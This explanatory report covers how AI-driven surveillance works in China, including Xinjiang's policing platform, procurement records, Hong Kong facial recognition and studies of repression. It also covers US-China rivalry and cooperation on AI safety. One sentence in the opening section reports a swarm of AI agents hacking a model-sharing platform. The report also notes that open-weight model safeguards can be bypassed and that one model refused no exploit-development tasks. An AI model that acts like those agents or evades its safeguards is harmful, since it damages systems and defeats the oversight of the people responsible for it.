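# Authoritarian AI surveillance and US-China competition over AI safety

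## How did AI surveillance and AI safety become one dispute between the US and China?

Police surveillance and the safety of advanced AI are different problems that mostly involve different technology. They have become one dispute because the debate over each now centers on which country should lead in AI and how hard it should try to stay ahead. The Chinese state uses AI to watch and police its population, and American politicians and company heads cite this when they argue that China must not lead. The US and China also build the world's strongest AI systems, so an agreement on the dangers of those systems would achieve little unless both joined it.

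### The terms

AI surveillance means using AI to identify, track or assess people from cameras, phones, messages and records. A simple example is a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against police photographs. More ambitious systems combine many kinds of records and give officers a list of people to investigate, as the policing platform in Xinjiang, in north-west China, has done. Much of this runs on specialised software, such as face-matching programs, which cannot write an email or plan a cyberattack.

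AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. Concern is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single frontier model can write software and answer medical questions. It can also carry out long tasks on a computer by itself, and engineers call a system that does this an agent. Misuse happens when a person uses these abilities to cause harm, such as by having a model write code to break into a computer system. Loss of control happens when a system acts in harmful ways that its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that such incidents have made calls for common global standards more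 urgent.

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its answers. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. AI chips are processors that do many of these calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs the best of them. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the one lesson of the past decade is that more compute builds better models. Whoever controls the chips therefore has some control over who can build a frontier model, which is why the US limits AI chip sales to China.

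### Who matters on each side

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handles US talks with China on AI, and the Commerce Department decides which chips may go there. The Commerce Department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its duties now combine safety and international rivalry. According to NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, CAISI looks for security vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems and assesses "the state of international AI competition" and the possible use of adversaries' systems for foreign influence.

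In China, Xi Jinping leads both the state and the Communist Party, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng is Bessent's counterpart in the talks. The Ministry of Public Security runs the national police and so creates much of the demand for surveillance. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including chatbots offered to the public.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading American models. Their main Chinese rivals include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. China's best-known surveillance firms are largely different companies. Hikvision and Dahua make cameras, while SenseTime and Megvii became known for face recognition. Some large companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, have worked in both fields. The overlap is only partial, so an American lead over Moonshot does not remove surveillance cameras in Xinjiang.

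### Where the models stand in late 2026

American models lead overall, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them. People can use a closed model only through services its developer controls.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's scores for publicly available models to calculate how long ago a closed model had first matched each open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score that an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

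The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it has since grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model has come out. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures put China further back. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged this Chinese model, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cyber skills it matched an Anthropic model from February. The seven-month average covers several years, and the gap seems to have been smaller lately. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models from any country trailed the closed frontier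 by four months on average. The indexes differ, so these figures don't establish a precise trend. A reasonable guess for the gap at the end of 2026 is three to six months.

Some headlines have gone much further. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). The same model was 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's count.

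These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the gap in points between two models depends heavily on the test. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview the same high-school math competition problems, and they scored 98.6% and 99.5%. On a harder, unpublished test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

Chinese developers trail American ones by more in compute than in model capability. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. How the Chinese firms stay so close is disputed. American agencies accuse several of them of training on the outputs of American models, which Beijing denies.

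The US and China also seek different kinds of lead in AI. American companies pursue the most capable model, while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper open ones, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to the cheaper alternative. One country could have the best model while most of the world uses the other country's models.

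### The chain of claims

The usual case for an American lead, together with the usual objections to it, comes down to five claims:

1. The Chinese state uses AI to repress people.
2. It therefore matters which country leads in AI.
3. The US should therefore race, meaning that it should build stronger systems as fast as it can so as to stay ahead.
4. Racing may make AI less safe.
5. Making AI safe may need China's cooperation.

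People often accept or reject the whole list at once, but it is possible to accept only part of it, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does. In an essay of September 12, 2026, he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", but he also called for a slowdown of AI development on safety grounds. He wanted the US to keep its chip restrictions so that China would slow down too, and he added that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". He therefore agrees that it matters who leads, but he does not conclude that the US should race at full speed.

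Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", and has resisted stronger regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the US. Beijing takes almost the opposite position. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that there was a "growing need" for cooperation on AI, ABC News reported.

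The argument that Chinese repression makes it important who leads in AI assumes that stronger models would give the Chinese state much more power over its own people, or let it extend that power abroad. Either effect is possible, but whether it would occur is a question of fact, and speakers often leave this premise out. Chinese police already have cameras, databases and face recognition, and they will keep them whoever builds the best models. People can also care who leads for reasons unrelated to surveillance, most obviously military power.

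The US could try to stay ahead of China by speeding up its own companies or by denying China chips, and these policies carry different risks. Bessent has also called for more American open-source models to counter the Chinese ones. The American models would compete for users more than for the frontier.

Racing can make AI less safe because a company that expects a rival to release a model next month has a reason to cut its own testing short. The counterargument is that a country with a comfortable lead, say six months, can use some of that time for testing. That holds only if the leader does use the time that way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, so a lead does not by itself make AI safe.

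Open-weight models are the main support for the last claim, that safety may depend on China. Developers build in safeguards that make their models refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass those safeguards. Even with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks in which CAISI had it develop working attacks on software. If Chinese developers publish models that match the best American models of a few months earlier, an American rule about dangerous abilities delays the spread of those abilities by about those few months. A counterargument is that new dangers appear first in the strongest systems, which are American, and that Washington can regulate those on its own.

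The two countries can also cooperate without giving up the race. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials favoured safety talks partly because these would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a competitive reason to talk. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an American proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents requires them to admit that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also thought the scheme was easily achievable, but expected it to do little to reduce the competition.

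### From 2017 to December 2026

- In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance firms, citing the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.
- In October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and named human rights abuses among its reasons alongside military uses.
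- In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI, at a summit in Britain.
- In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).
- On November 19, 2026, three days after Washington had tightened its chip rules again, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and they are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

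## How does AI surveillance work in China?

AI surveillance in China has six steps. Officials and machines collect data, software identifies the people in it, databases join the records about each person, and rules or models flag some people as suspicious. The system then alerts the police, who decide what to do. Face recognition, the best-known part, belongs only to the identification step, and officials still do much of the other work by hand.

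Two studies describe the chain in the most detail. *State of Surveillance* (2020), from the online magazine ChinaFile, examines what local governments across China had asked to buy. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), from Human Rights Watch, reverse-engineers a phone app that police used in Xinjiang.

### From the camera to the police visit

Collecting surveillance data depends mainly on where officials put equipment, and very little on AI. In 2019, officials in Xiqiao, a district of roughly 300,000 people in southern China, planned to add 300 face-recognition cameras to more than 1,100 older cameras. ChinaFile found that a visitor climbing the local mountain would pass ten points where a camera could photograph her face. WiFi sniffers, sometimes mounted just below cameras, pick up the identifying codes of phones within range, which police can try to match to faces.

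Purchases and travel also provide data. Drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, and police in a district of Harbin, in the north-east, wanted to track people's rail tickets, hotel stays and bank transactions. Officials also collect a great deal of information in person. According to Human Rights Watch, from 2014 Xinjiang's government sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit homes regularly, question families and type the answers into apps. Surveillance outside Xinjiang has large gaps. When Chongxin county, in the north-western province of Gansu, sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for face recognition.

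The second step, identification, relies most on AI. Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists. It reports a match when two lists are more similar than a threshold that the operator sets. Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer wanted people (false negatives) but flag more harmless ones (false positives).

Even a good system raises many false alarms in a crowd. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera in a day, ten of them are on a police list, and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand of the others. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, and an officer has to sort them. In 2019, a Communist Party office in Hangzhou bought a system that could hold 999 blacklists, each with its own alarm threshold, so its users could accept more false alarms for one group than for another. Officials in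 several places also wanted software that could recognise a person's ethnicity, and some asked specifically for a way to pick out Uyghurs.

Police rely heavily on the national identity number to join records. Citizens need it for many public and private services, so police can use it to connect a person's face with a phone, a car and a hotel stay. In Tibet, police systems combine face recognition with data on people's internet browsing, apps and DNA, according to Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data*. But in 2020 no single database held all of the country's surveillance data, and ChinaFile found that even an advanced tracking system might lose track of a person who crossed a county line.

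Next, the system has to flag suspicious people. Two counties in Gansu wanted software that would give everyone on camera a daily score based on behaviour such as entering an area for the first time, or entering and not coming out. The Harbin police wanted to train a program on past terrorism cases so that it could "classify and make predictions about all people". Because police files record whom the police investigated, such a program will tend to pick out the kinds of people officers already suspect.

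An alert may be a text message. Officials in one district of Jinan wanted the police to get one whenever a car entered the district for the first time. At checkpoints in Xinjiang, an alert can be an alarm. In the summer of 2019, Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her ID at a shopping mall in Xinjiang and looked into the camera. The alarm went off and guards pulled her aside, according to ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020). She got around such checks by saying she had forgotten her ID and acting like a wealthy student from China's Han majority, so the checks worked only if the guards insisted on them.

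Officials decide what happens after an alert. They may question someone or search a phone. In Xinjiang, they may also bar a person from leaving the area or entering public places. The most serious outcome there is detention, with no right to a lawyer.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is one of the main surveillance systems in Xinjiang, and the best documented. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, supplies it. The platform gathers data from cameras, WiFi sniffers, checkpoints and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate. Chinese authorities justify such systems as a defence against terrorism, after violence that included the 2014 bombing of a market in Ürümqi, the regional capital. They say the systems target terrorists "with precision".

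Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 copy of the officers' app in early 2018, and the Berlin security firm Cure53 reverse engineered it. The researchers had no password, so they could not log in or see data about real people. They could work out what the app prompted officers to do, but not how often officers did it or how the central system chose its targets.

Officers used the app to record personal details, from blood type to the colour of a car, and to report anything suspicious. The app also gave them "investigative missions" to check on particular people. The behaviour that the authorities treated as suspicious included:

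- using a phone registered to someone else
- using more electricity than "normal"
- driving a car registered to someone else
- leaving one's registered home area without police permission
- staying abroad "for too long"
- rarely talking to neighbours and often avoiding the front door
- donating to a mosque, or preaching the Quran without authorisation
- using any of 51 internet tools, among them WhatsApp, Viber and many VPNs (which hide what a user does online)
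- being related to someone who had a new phone number or links abroad

In a mission about a person who had stayed abroad too long, the platform sent an officer the person's destination, reason for leaving and last recorded movement. The officer questioned the person, or the family if the person was still away, and entered the names of any contacts abroad. If the person was present, the officer also searched their phone for VPNs, "unusual software" and violent videos. The officer then noted whether the person's activities abroad seemed suspicious. The authorities sent some of the people the platform flagged to political education camps, which at the time held up to one million people, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considered credible.

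Very little of this surveillance needs advanced AI. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate the driver". Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more complex analysis, but it concluded that the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed.

Better software would not have solved the main problem either, which is that the platform's rules treat harmless acts as signs of danger. If the platform flags a man for using WhatsApp and he does use it, the software has applied the rule correctly, but he is still a false positive. A more accurate system would only find more people like him.

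Officials also had to work hard to keep up with the platform, and one complained that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from the effort. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those who fell short, especially officials from ethnic minorities, risked detention themselves. Officials under this threat probably found it safer to mark someone they were unsure about as suspicious than to clear them.

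Later evidence comes mostly from leaks and purchase records. The Intercept (2021) reported that a leaked Ürümqi police database contained evidence that the authorities were collecting millions of text messages, phone contacts and call records, along with shopping and banking records. Police had flagged former residents as terrorists after they moved abroad and applied for asylum. The leak confirms that mass collection took place and that harmless people ended up on terrorism lists. It is unclear how closely today's platform resembles the 2017 version.

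### The social credit score

China has no single national social credit score that goes up or down with each citizen's behaviour, though many people outside the country believe that it has one. The belief had some basis in official ambitions. Xiao (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, wrote that officials were working on a nationwide system "intended to assess the conduct of every Chinese citizen".

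China's social credit system is a loose collection of government records and blacklists, mostly about whether companies and individuals have obeyed particular laws. The best-known blacklist names people who have not paid court-ordered debts, and it can stop them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents, but these did not grow into a national score. Foreign reports have confused the government's system with Sesame Credit, a private score from an Alibaba affiliate.

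Social credit blacklists can seriously harm the people on them, but social credit is largely separate from the police systems. The daily scores that the two Gansu counties wanted are closer to the popular idea of social credit than anything in the actual social credit system. Those scores were local and meant for officials watching for threats.

### What purchase records reveal

Chinese government offices publish many of their tenders and contracts, which are the best public evidence of how far surveillance has spread. ChinaFile collected 76,375 notices from June 2004 to May 2020. Each contained a term related to surveillance and named a buyer with a role in monitoring the public, such as a police bureau. Because one purchase could produce several notices, ChinaFile also compiled a smaller set of 22,061 notices showing that a company had won the contract.

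In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment. One contract notice from 2009 mentioned the "human face", compared with about 470 from 2019. Notices from 2016 to 2020 that mentioned Sharp Eyes, a national programme to cover important public spaces with cameras, totalled more than 14 billion renminbi ($2.1 billion).

The set greatly underrepresents Xinjiang, which accounts for only 176 of the 76,375 notices even though the authorities were building heavily there at the time. ChinaFile thought officials had probably deleted notices after news reports about them.

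*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS published on September 29, 2026, covers Tibet, the Uyghur region (Xinjiang), Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. C4ADS went through nearly 350,000 procurement records, including about 166,000 from Inner Mongolia and 134,000 from Xinjiang, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

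The C4ADS and ChinaFile totals are not comparable, although the C4ADS total is several times larger. ChinaFile counted only notices already filtered for surveillance, whereas C4ADS counted every record it searched. C4ADS then flagged records that contained at least two of 165 Chinese terms, such as "biometrics" and "big data". *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) explained that one term alone could appear in an ordinary contract. In Xinjiang, 368 contracts passed the two-term test, well under 1% of the records.

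Police bureaus were the listed buyers in 55 of the 368 contracts, or 15%, yet Kondi describes them as the primary buyers of surveillance equipment. They could still be the largest single group of buyers if many different agencies share the other contracts, in which case much of the buying in Xinjiang happens outside the police. The contracts are also spread across many suppliers. The largest in Xinjiang had 14 of the flagged contracts, and the local branch of the phone company China Mobile had ten. Kondi also found that police are buying AI-enabled biometric technology, which recognises people by their faces or other bodily features.

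C4ADS warned that the most sensitive contracts may never appear online and that comparisons between regions are only indicative. For example, the records from Inner Mongolia go back to 2013, while most of those from Xinjiang start in 2020. A more basic limit of both studies is that they measure only purchases. A contract for 400 cameras is good evidence of what officials want, but weaker evidence that the cameras work or that anyone watches the footage.

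### Adding AI to a divided bureaucracy

More than 8,500 state and party bodies appeared as buyers in ChinaFile's smaller set. Each tended to build its own system, and even the Ministry of Public Security had at least six separate databases. Beijing has tried for years to link these systems. A 2015 national policy called for all cameras in key public areas to be connected. Netaskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters* reports that a "smart policing" campaign pressed provincial police forces to combine their data from 2017.

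The newest version of this effort is intelligentization, the official Chinese term for building AI into the work of police and other state bodies. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei and Rinaldi, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, calls it "a workaround, not a restructuring". Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security, but he has not unified the many offices that carry out the work. Intelligentization leaves those offices and their reporting lines in place and adds AI platforms that give the central leadership a better view of what the offices are doing.

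AI is useful for surveillance in China because it can match names and faces across databases that were not designed to work together. But the surveillance platform still depends on the same local offices to enter accurate information and respond to alarms. If a local official enters false information to meet a target, the leadership sees that false information sooner.

Mei and Rinaldi warn that the push for AI, which is meant to remove old vulnerabilities, may create new ones. The Ürümqi leak suggests, for example, that joining more records in one database lets an intruder steal more at once.

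Experts disagree about how much the fragmentation matters. Maya Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told ChinaFile in 2020 that her organisation had documented purchases of equipment for joining police data, but knew much less about whether the data had been joined. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also speaking in 2020, thought outsiders made too much of the chaos, because the projects take many years and the authorities were steadily standardising them. The RAND study suggests that six years later the bureaucracy was still divided, though leaders may now have a better view of what its different parts are doing.

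### Facial recognition in Hong Kong

On November 16, 2026, Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, a network of more than 10,000 cameras that the city's government launched in 2024. The cameras are on lampposts, government buildings and police vehicles. The police plan to have 60,000 by 2028, and the authorities want to connect the cameras in shopping malls too.

Hong Kong police said their camera network helps them prevent and investigate crime, keep public order and protect national security, according to *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. They said facial recognition would save officers time reviewing footage and could help them find missing people, such as children lost in a crowd.

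They also promised limits. Only a small number of trained officers may use facial recognition, and they need a supervisor's approval each time. The system logs every use, and an officer has to review anything it flags before the police act. The police will delete footage within 31 days and facial recognition data within 180.

If the police keep to these rules, SmartView will be much narrower than the Xinjiang platform, which prompts officers to investigate people for using too much electricity. But the rules are the police's own, and Zhao named no outside body that would check the logs. The system can find government critics in a crowd as well as lost children, and national security is a very broad purpose in Hong Kong. Security laws that took effect in 2020 criminalized vaguely defined acts such as "collusion with foreign forces", and the authorities have punished nearly 2,000 people for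 political crimes since 2019, according to Tatlow and Feng.

### Language models and other new products

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do some of the reading that surveillance has always needed many people to do. A police force that copies millions of text messages cannot read them all, but a model can search them for a topic or summarise one person's conversations. Models could also help censors catch jokes and code words that a filter for banned words misses, because they can often work out what the writer meant. Chinese internet companies have a use for this because, as Xiao described, rules from 2012 gave them a greater role in removing and reporting offending posts.

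How widely Chinese police use language models is harder to establish. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies promoted analysis with such models at a police trade fair in Beijing in June 2026. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a set of patents for AI surveillance. Their criteria for a "high risk" person include having no steady job for over a year, staying indoors for a week or more, and spreading inflammatory comments online more than three times in a month. These criteria resemble the Xinjiang rules of 2017. China Media Project considers it clear that AI is entering neighbourhood surveillance, but leaves open whether officials will fully deploy these systems.

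None of these uses requires the world's best model. A police bureau can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, and sorting messages by topic is far easier than the tasks on which American models lead. The chips don't have to be the best either. In a separate study of Xinjiang, C4ADS (2026) examined a case involving vocational schools in which government documents called for chips too weak to fall under American export controls.

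Some of the other products on sale go well beyond what anyone has shown to work. At the Beijing fair, the camera maker Tiandy demonstrated a device that it said could measure the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of six people at once in about ten seconds. Tiandy recommended it for rooms where suspects wait for interrogation and claimed that its vital-sign readings were more than 90% accurate. Police could not tell from even a perfect reading whether a suspect was guilty, since innocent people are also nervous in police stations.

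*How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes another fair, in Jiangsu province in September, where companies offered AI lie detection and a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife at it. A robot that works in a demonstration may still do badly on a crowded street.

The evidence is weakest for claims that the systems can predict crimes or read minds, most of which come from companies selling the technology and officials justifying their budgets. It is much better for simpler functions. Checkpoints in Xinjiang stop people whose IDs trigger an alarm, and the police collect phone records in bulk.

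Outside Xinjiang, it is rarely possible to prove that even ordinary face recognition led to a particular arrest. In February 2020 police caught Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights advocate who had been in hiding for nearly two months and had stopped using a mobile phone. He had sometimes gone out to exercise and eat, so a camera may have recognised him, or someone may have informed on him. Wang told ChinaFile that definitive evidence in such cases was extremely hard to find.

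## How far does AI surveillance strengthen authoritarian rule?

AI surveillance seems to help the Chinese state contain protests and find its opponents. But the measured effects are moderate, and no study has shown that the Communist Party would lose power without AI surveillance. The main statistical studies also use data from before language models, so they cannot show how much today's systems add.

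The effect is hard to measure because police buy more surveillance where they expect trouble. Someone comparing cities might find the most cameras in the cities with the most unrest and conclude that cameras cause protests. Researchers therefore look for differences in surveillance or unrest that have some other cause, such as the weather.

### Facial recognition and protests

Police in China buy more facial recognition after local unrest, and the purchases then seem to make further unrest less likely. The economics paper *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested both effects across prefectures, which usually cover a city and the counties around it. It compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a global database of news reports, with government purchasing records that included 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition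 companies.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen beforehand, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest.

A further check used local weather, such as thunder or heavy rain, which helps determine whether a city has unrest when there is unrest elsewhere in China. Weather is unlikely to affect police software purchases directly, so purchases that follow weather-driven unrest are probably a response to the unrest itself. With this method, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases was nearly twice as large.

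To find out whether the purchases worked, the economists tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where police already had a lot of facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of facial recognition cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and an extra standard deviation of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably isn't just a sign of richer or better-run local governments.

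The extra facial-recognition AI made almost no difference to unrest in average weather, so it seems to have damped flare-ups rather than reduced overall unrest by a quarter. The statistical evidence is weaker here than for the purchases. In the simplest version of the test, a result this strong would occur by chance 5% to 10% of the time if AI had no effect, although some other versions gave stronger evidence.

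Prefectures also chose how much AI to buy, and using the weather does not fully solve that problem. Beraja and colleagues found that past unrest, police hiring and the ambitions of local leaders could not explain the result, but some other difference between the prefectures might.

The suppliers benefited too. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, though from a low base, since the economists found only 176 export deals among 7,837 firms.

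Repression and innovation can therefore reinforce each other, at least in facial recognition. But most of the new products were small advances, so they do not show that police contracts help Chinese companies build frontier models. The economists also write that they do not think China's stability comes primarily from AI "(yet)".

### More arrests, less welfare

A government that cannot tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep nearly everyone content, for example with welfare and public services. If surveillance identifies the opponents, the government can arrest them instead, which is cheaper. The political scientist Xu therefore predicted in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that surveillance would lead to more arrests and less welfare.

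The test used the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme that began in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, stations and internet cafés. If someone on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had completed this phase by 2005 and some 280 had not, so Xu could compare how spending changed in the two groups.

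Counties with completed systems increased their security spending 3.6% to 11.6% more than other counties, depending on the statistical method. Their welfare spending grew more slowly, and the extra police spending was too small to explain the difference. This fits the theory that local governments felt less need to buy support.

In the second phase, 660 pilot counties received networks of street cameras in three waves, completed between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a list kept by a US congressional commission. Pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, against an average of 0.13, an increase that Xu describes as a near doubling. That is about one more recorded prisoner per county every ten years. The list surely misses many cases, so the true number may be much higher.

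The evidence on public services was more mixed. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have had, but there was no clear effect on welfare centres or school enrolment.

By 2017, the pilot counties were no longer detaining more political prisoners than the others. The police may already have arrested most active dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to hide, but Xu could not tell which. Much of the Golden Shield consisted of databases and identity checks, and facial recognition came later. These results therefore show what digital surveillance can do with little AI.

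### The calibration dilemma

Surveillance that helps the police on average can still create new opponents of the government. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that every system for predicting who is dangerous faces a "calibration dilemma". As with face recognition, lowering the threshold for flagging people reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and the people wrongly flagged may turn against the government.

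The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a region of 10 million are organising against the government. On a loose setting, the system catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On a strict setting, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 400 |
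| Harmless people flagged | 99,990 | 9,999 |
| Organisers as a share of everyone flagged | 0.9% | 5.7% |

On the loose setting, the system wrongly flags only 1% of harmless people, but that amounts to 111 harmless people for every organiser it flags. The strict setting flags about 90,000 fewer harmless people but misses 300 more organisers, and about 17 of every 18 people it flags are still harmless.

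Anastasopoulos gives a similar example in an interview (Gultasli's *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*). A system finds 100 real threats but wrongly flags 100,000 other people, and some of them become threats because of how the state then treats them. If only one in 100 of the people wrongly flagged became a threat, the system would create 1,000 new threats while finding 100.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors in a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten controls at sensitive moments and harm too many people. Beijing then loosens the controls to limit the backlash, until new threats lead officials to tighten them again.

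Since 2022, large internet platforms in China have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms in a national registry. This has been cited as evidence that the state worries about calibration, but the registry covers software that decides what people see online, so it shows little about how police set the thresholds for flagging suspects.

### Was the end of zero-covid an example?

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy. For nearly three years, local officials enforced strict lockdowns and monitored people's movements. In November 2022, protests broke out across the country, and many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any banned words. On December 7, Beijing announced its broadest easing of the rules.

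This seems to fit the whiplash theory only partly. Tight controls did hurt a great many harmless people, and the government abruptly backed down. But most people were stuck at home because officials had locked down whole neighbourhoods, not because an algorithm had misjudged them. Even a perfect system for predicting infections would not have helped them unless officials had also changed the policy.

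Officials in Henan province had also falsely labelled people as having covid to stop them from protesting over a banking scandal. Anastasopoulos counts them as false positives, meaning harmless people whom the system marked as a risk. But officials mislabelled them on purpose, so better software would not have prevented this.

The government had other reasons to end zero-covid, including the strain on the economy and on the officials who enforced it. It also kept surveilling dissidents when it loosened its health controls. The theory predicts a repeated cycle in how the state looks for political threats, but zero-covid ended once and did not come back.

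Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave a simpler explanation for the protests in Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* She said that the lockdowns had worsened daily life for a large share of the population. She was not sure that false positives would provoke a similar backlash if they harmed only a small share of people. The end of zero-covid is good evidence that controls on nearly everyone can provoke mass protest, but weak evidence that errors in political surveillance will do so.

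### Does the government mind false positives?

A government may accept many false positives if they fall on people with little power or frighten others into obedience. In Xinjiang, for example, no revolt forced the authorities to stop their mass detentions. Pan argues that Chinese officials are willing to accept many false positives to avoid false negatives. That makes sense for an official whose career would suffer more from one unexpected protest than from 100 unnecessary police visits.

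The resentment a false positive causes also depends on what the police do next. If they briefly check the phones of the 99,990 harmless people in the example, most of those people will probably be annoyed and do nothing. If they detain them all, hundreds of thousands of relatives will know that the state has imprisoned an innocent person.

Surveillance can also work through fear, even if the software cannot recognise a single face. If the cameras frighten 800 of the 1,000 organisers into staying at home, they stop more people than the strict setting does by catching 600. In the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, Anastasopoulos says that much of AI's power for authoritarian leaders lies in the belief that it sees everything. He calls that belief a bluff, which weakens as people find ways around the system. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems under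 different kinds of government, similarly concludes that the features that help authoritarianism do not depend on highly accurate or advanced AI.

There is some evidence that surveillance deters political participation. In experiments, Xu (2022) found this effect for both digital surveillance and human informers. A national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in the port city of Tianjin supported the result. Xu also argues that digital surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance because it feels less intrusive than an informer.

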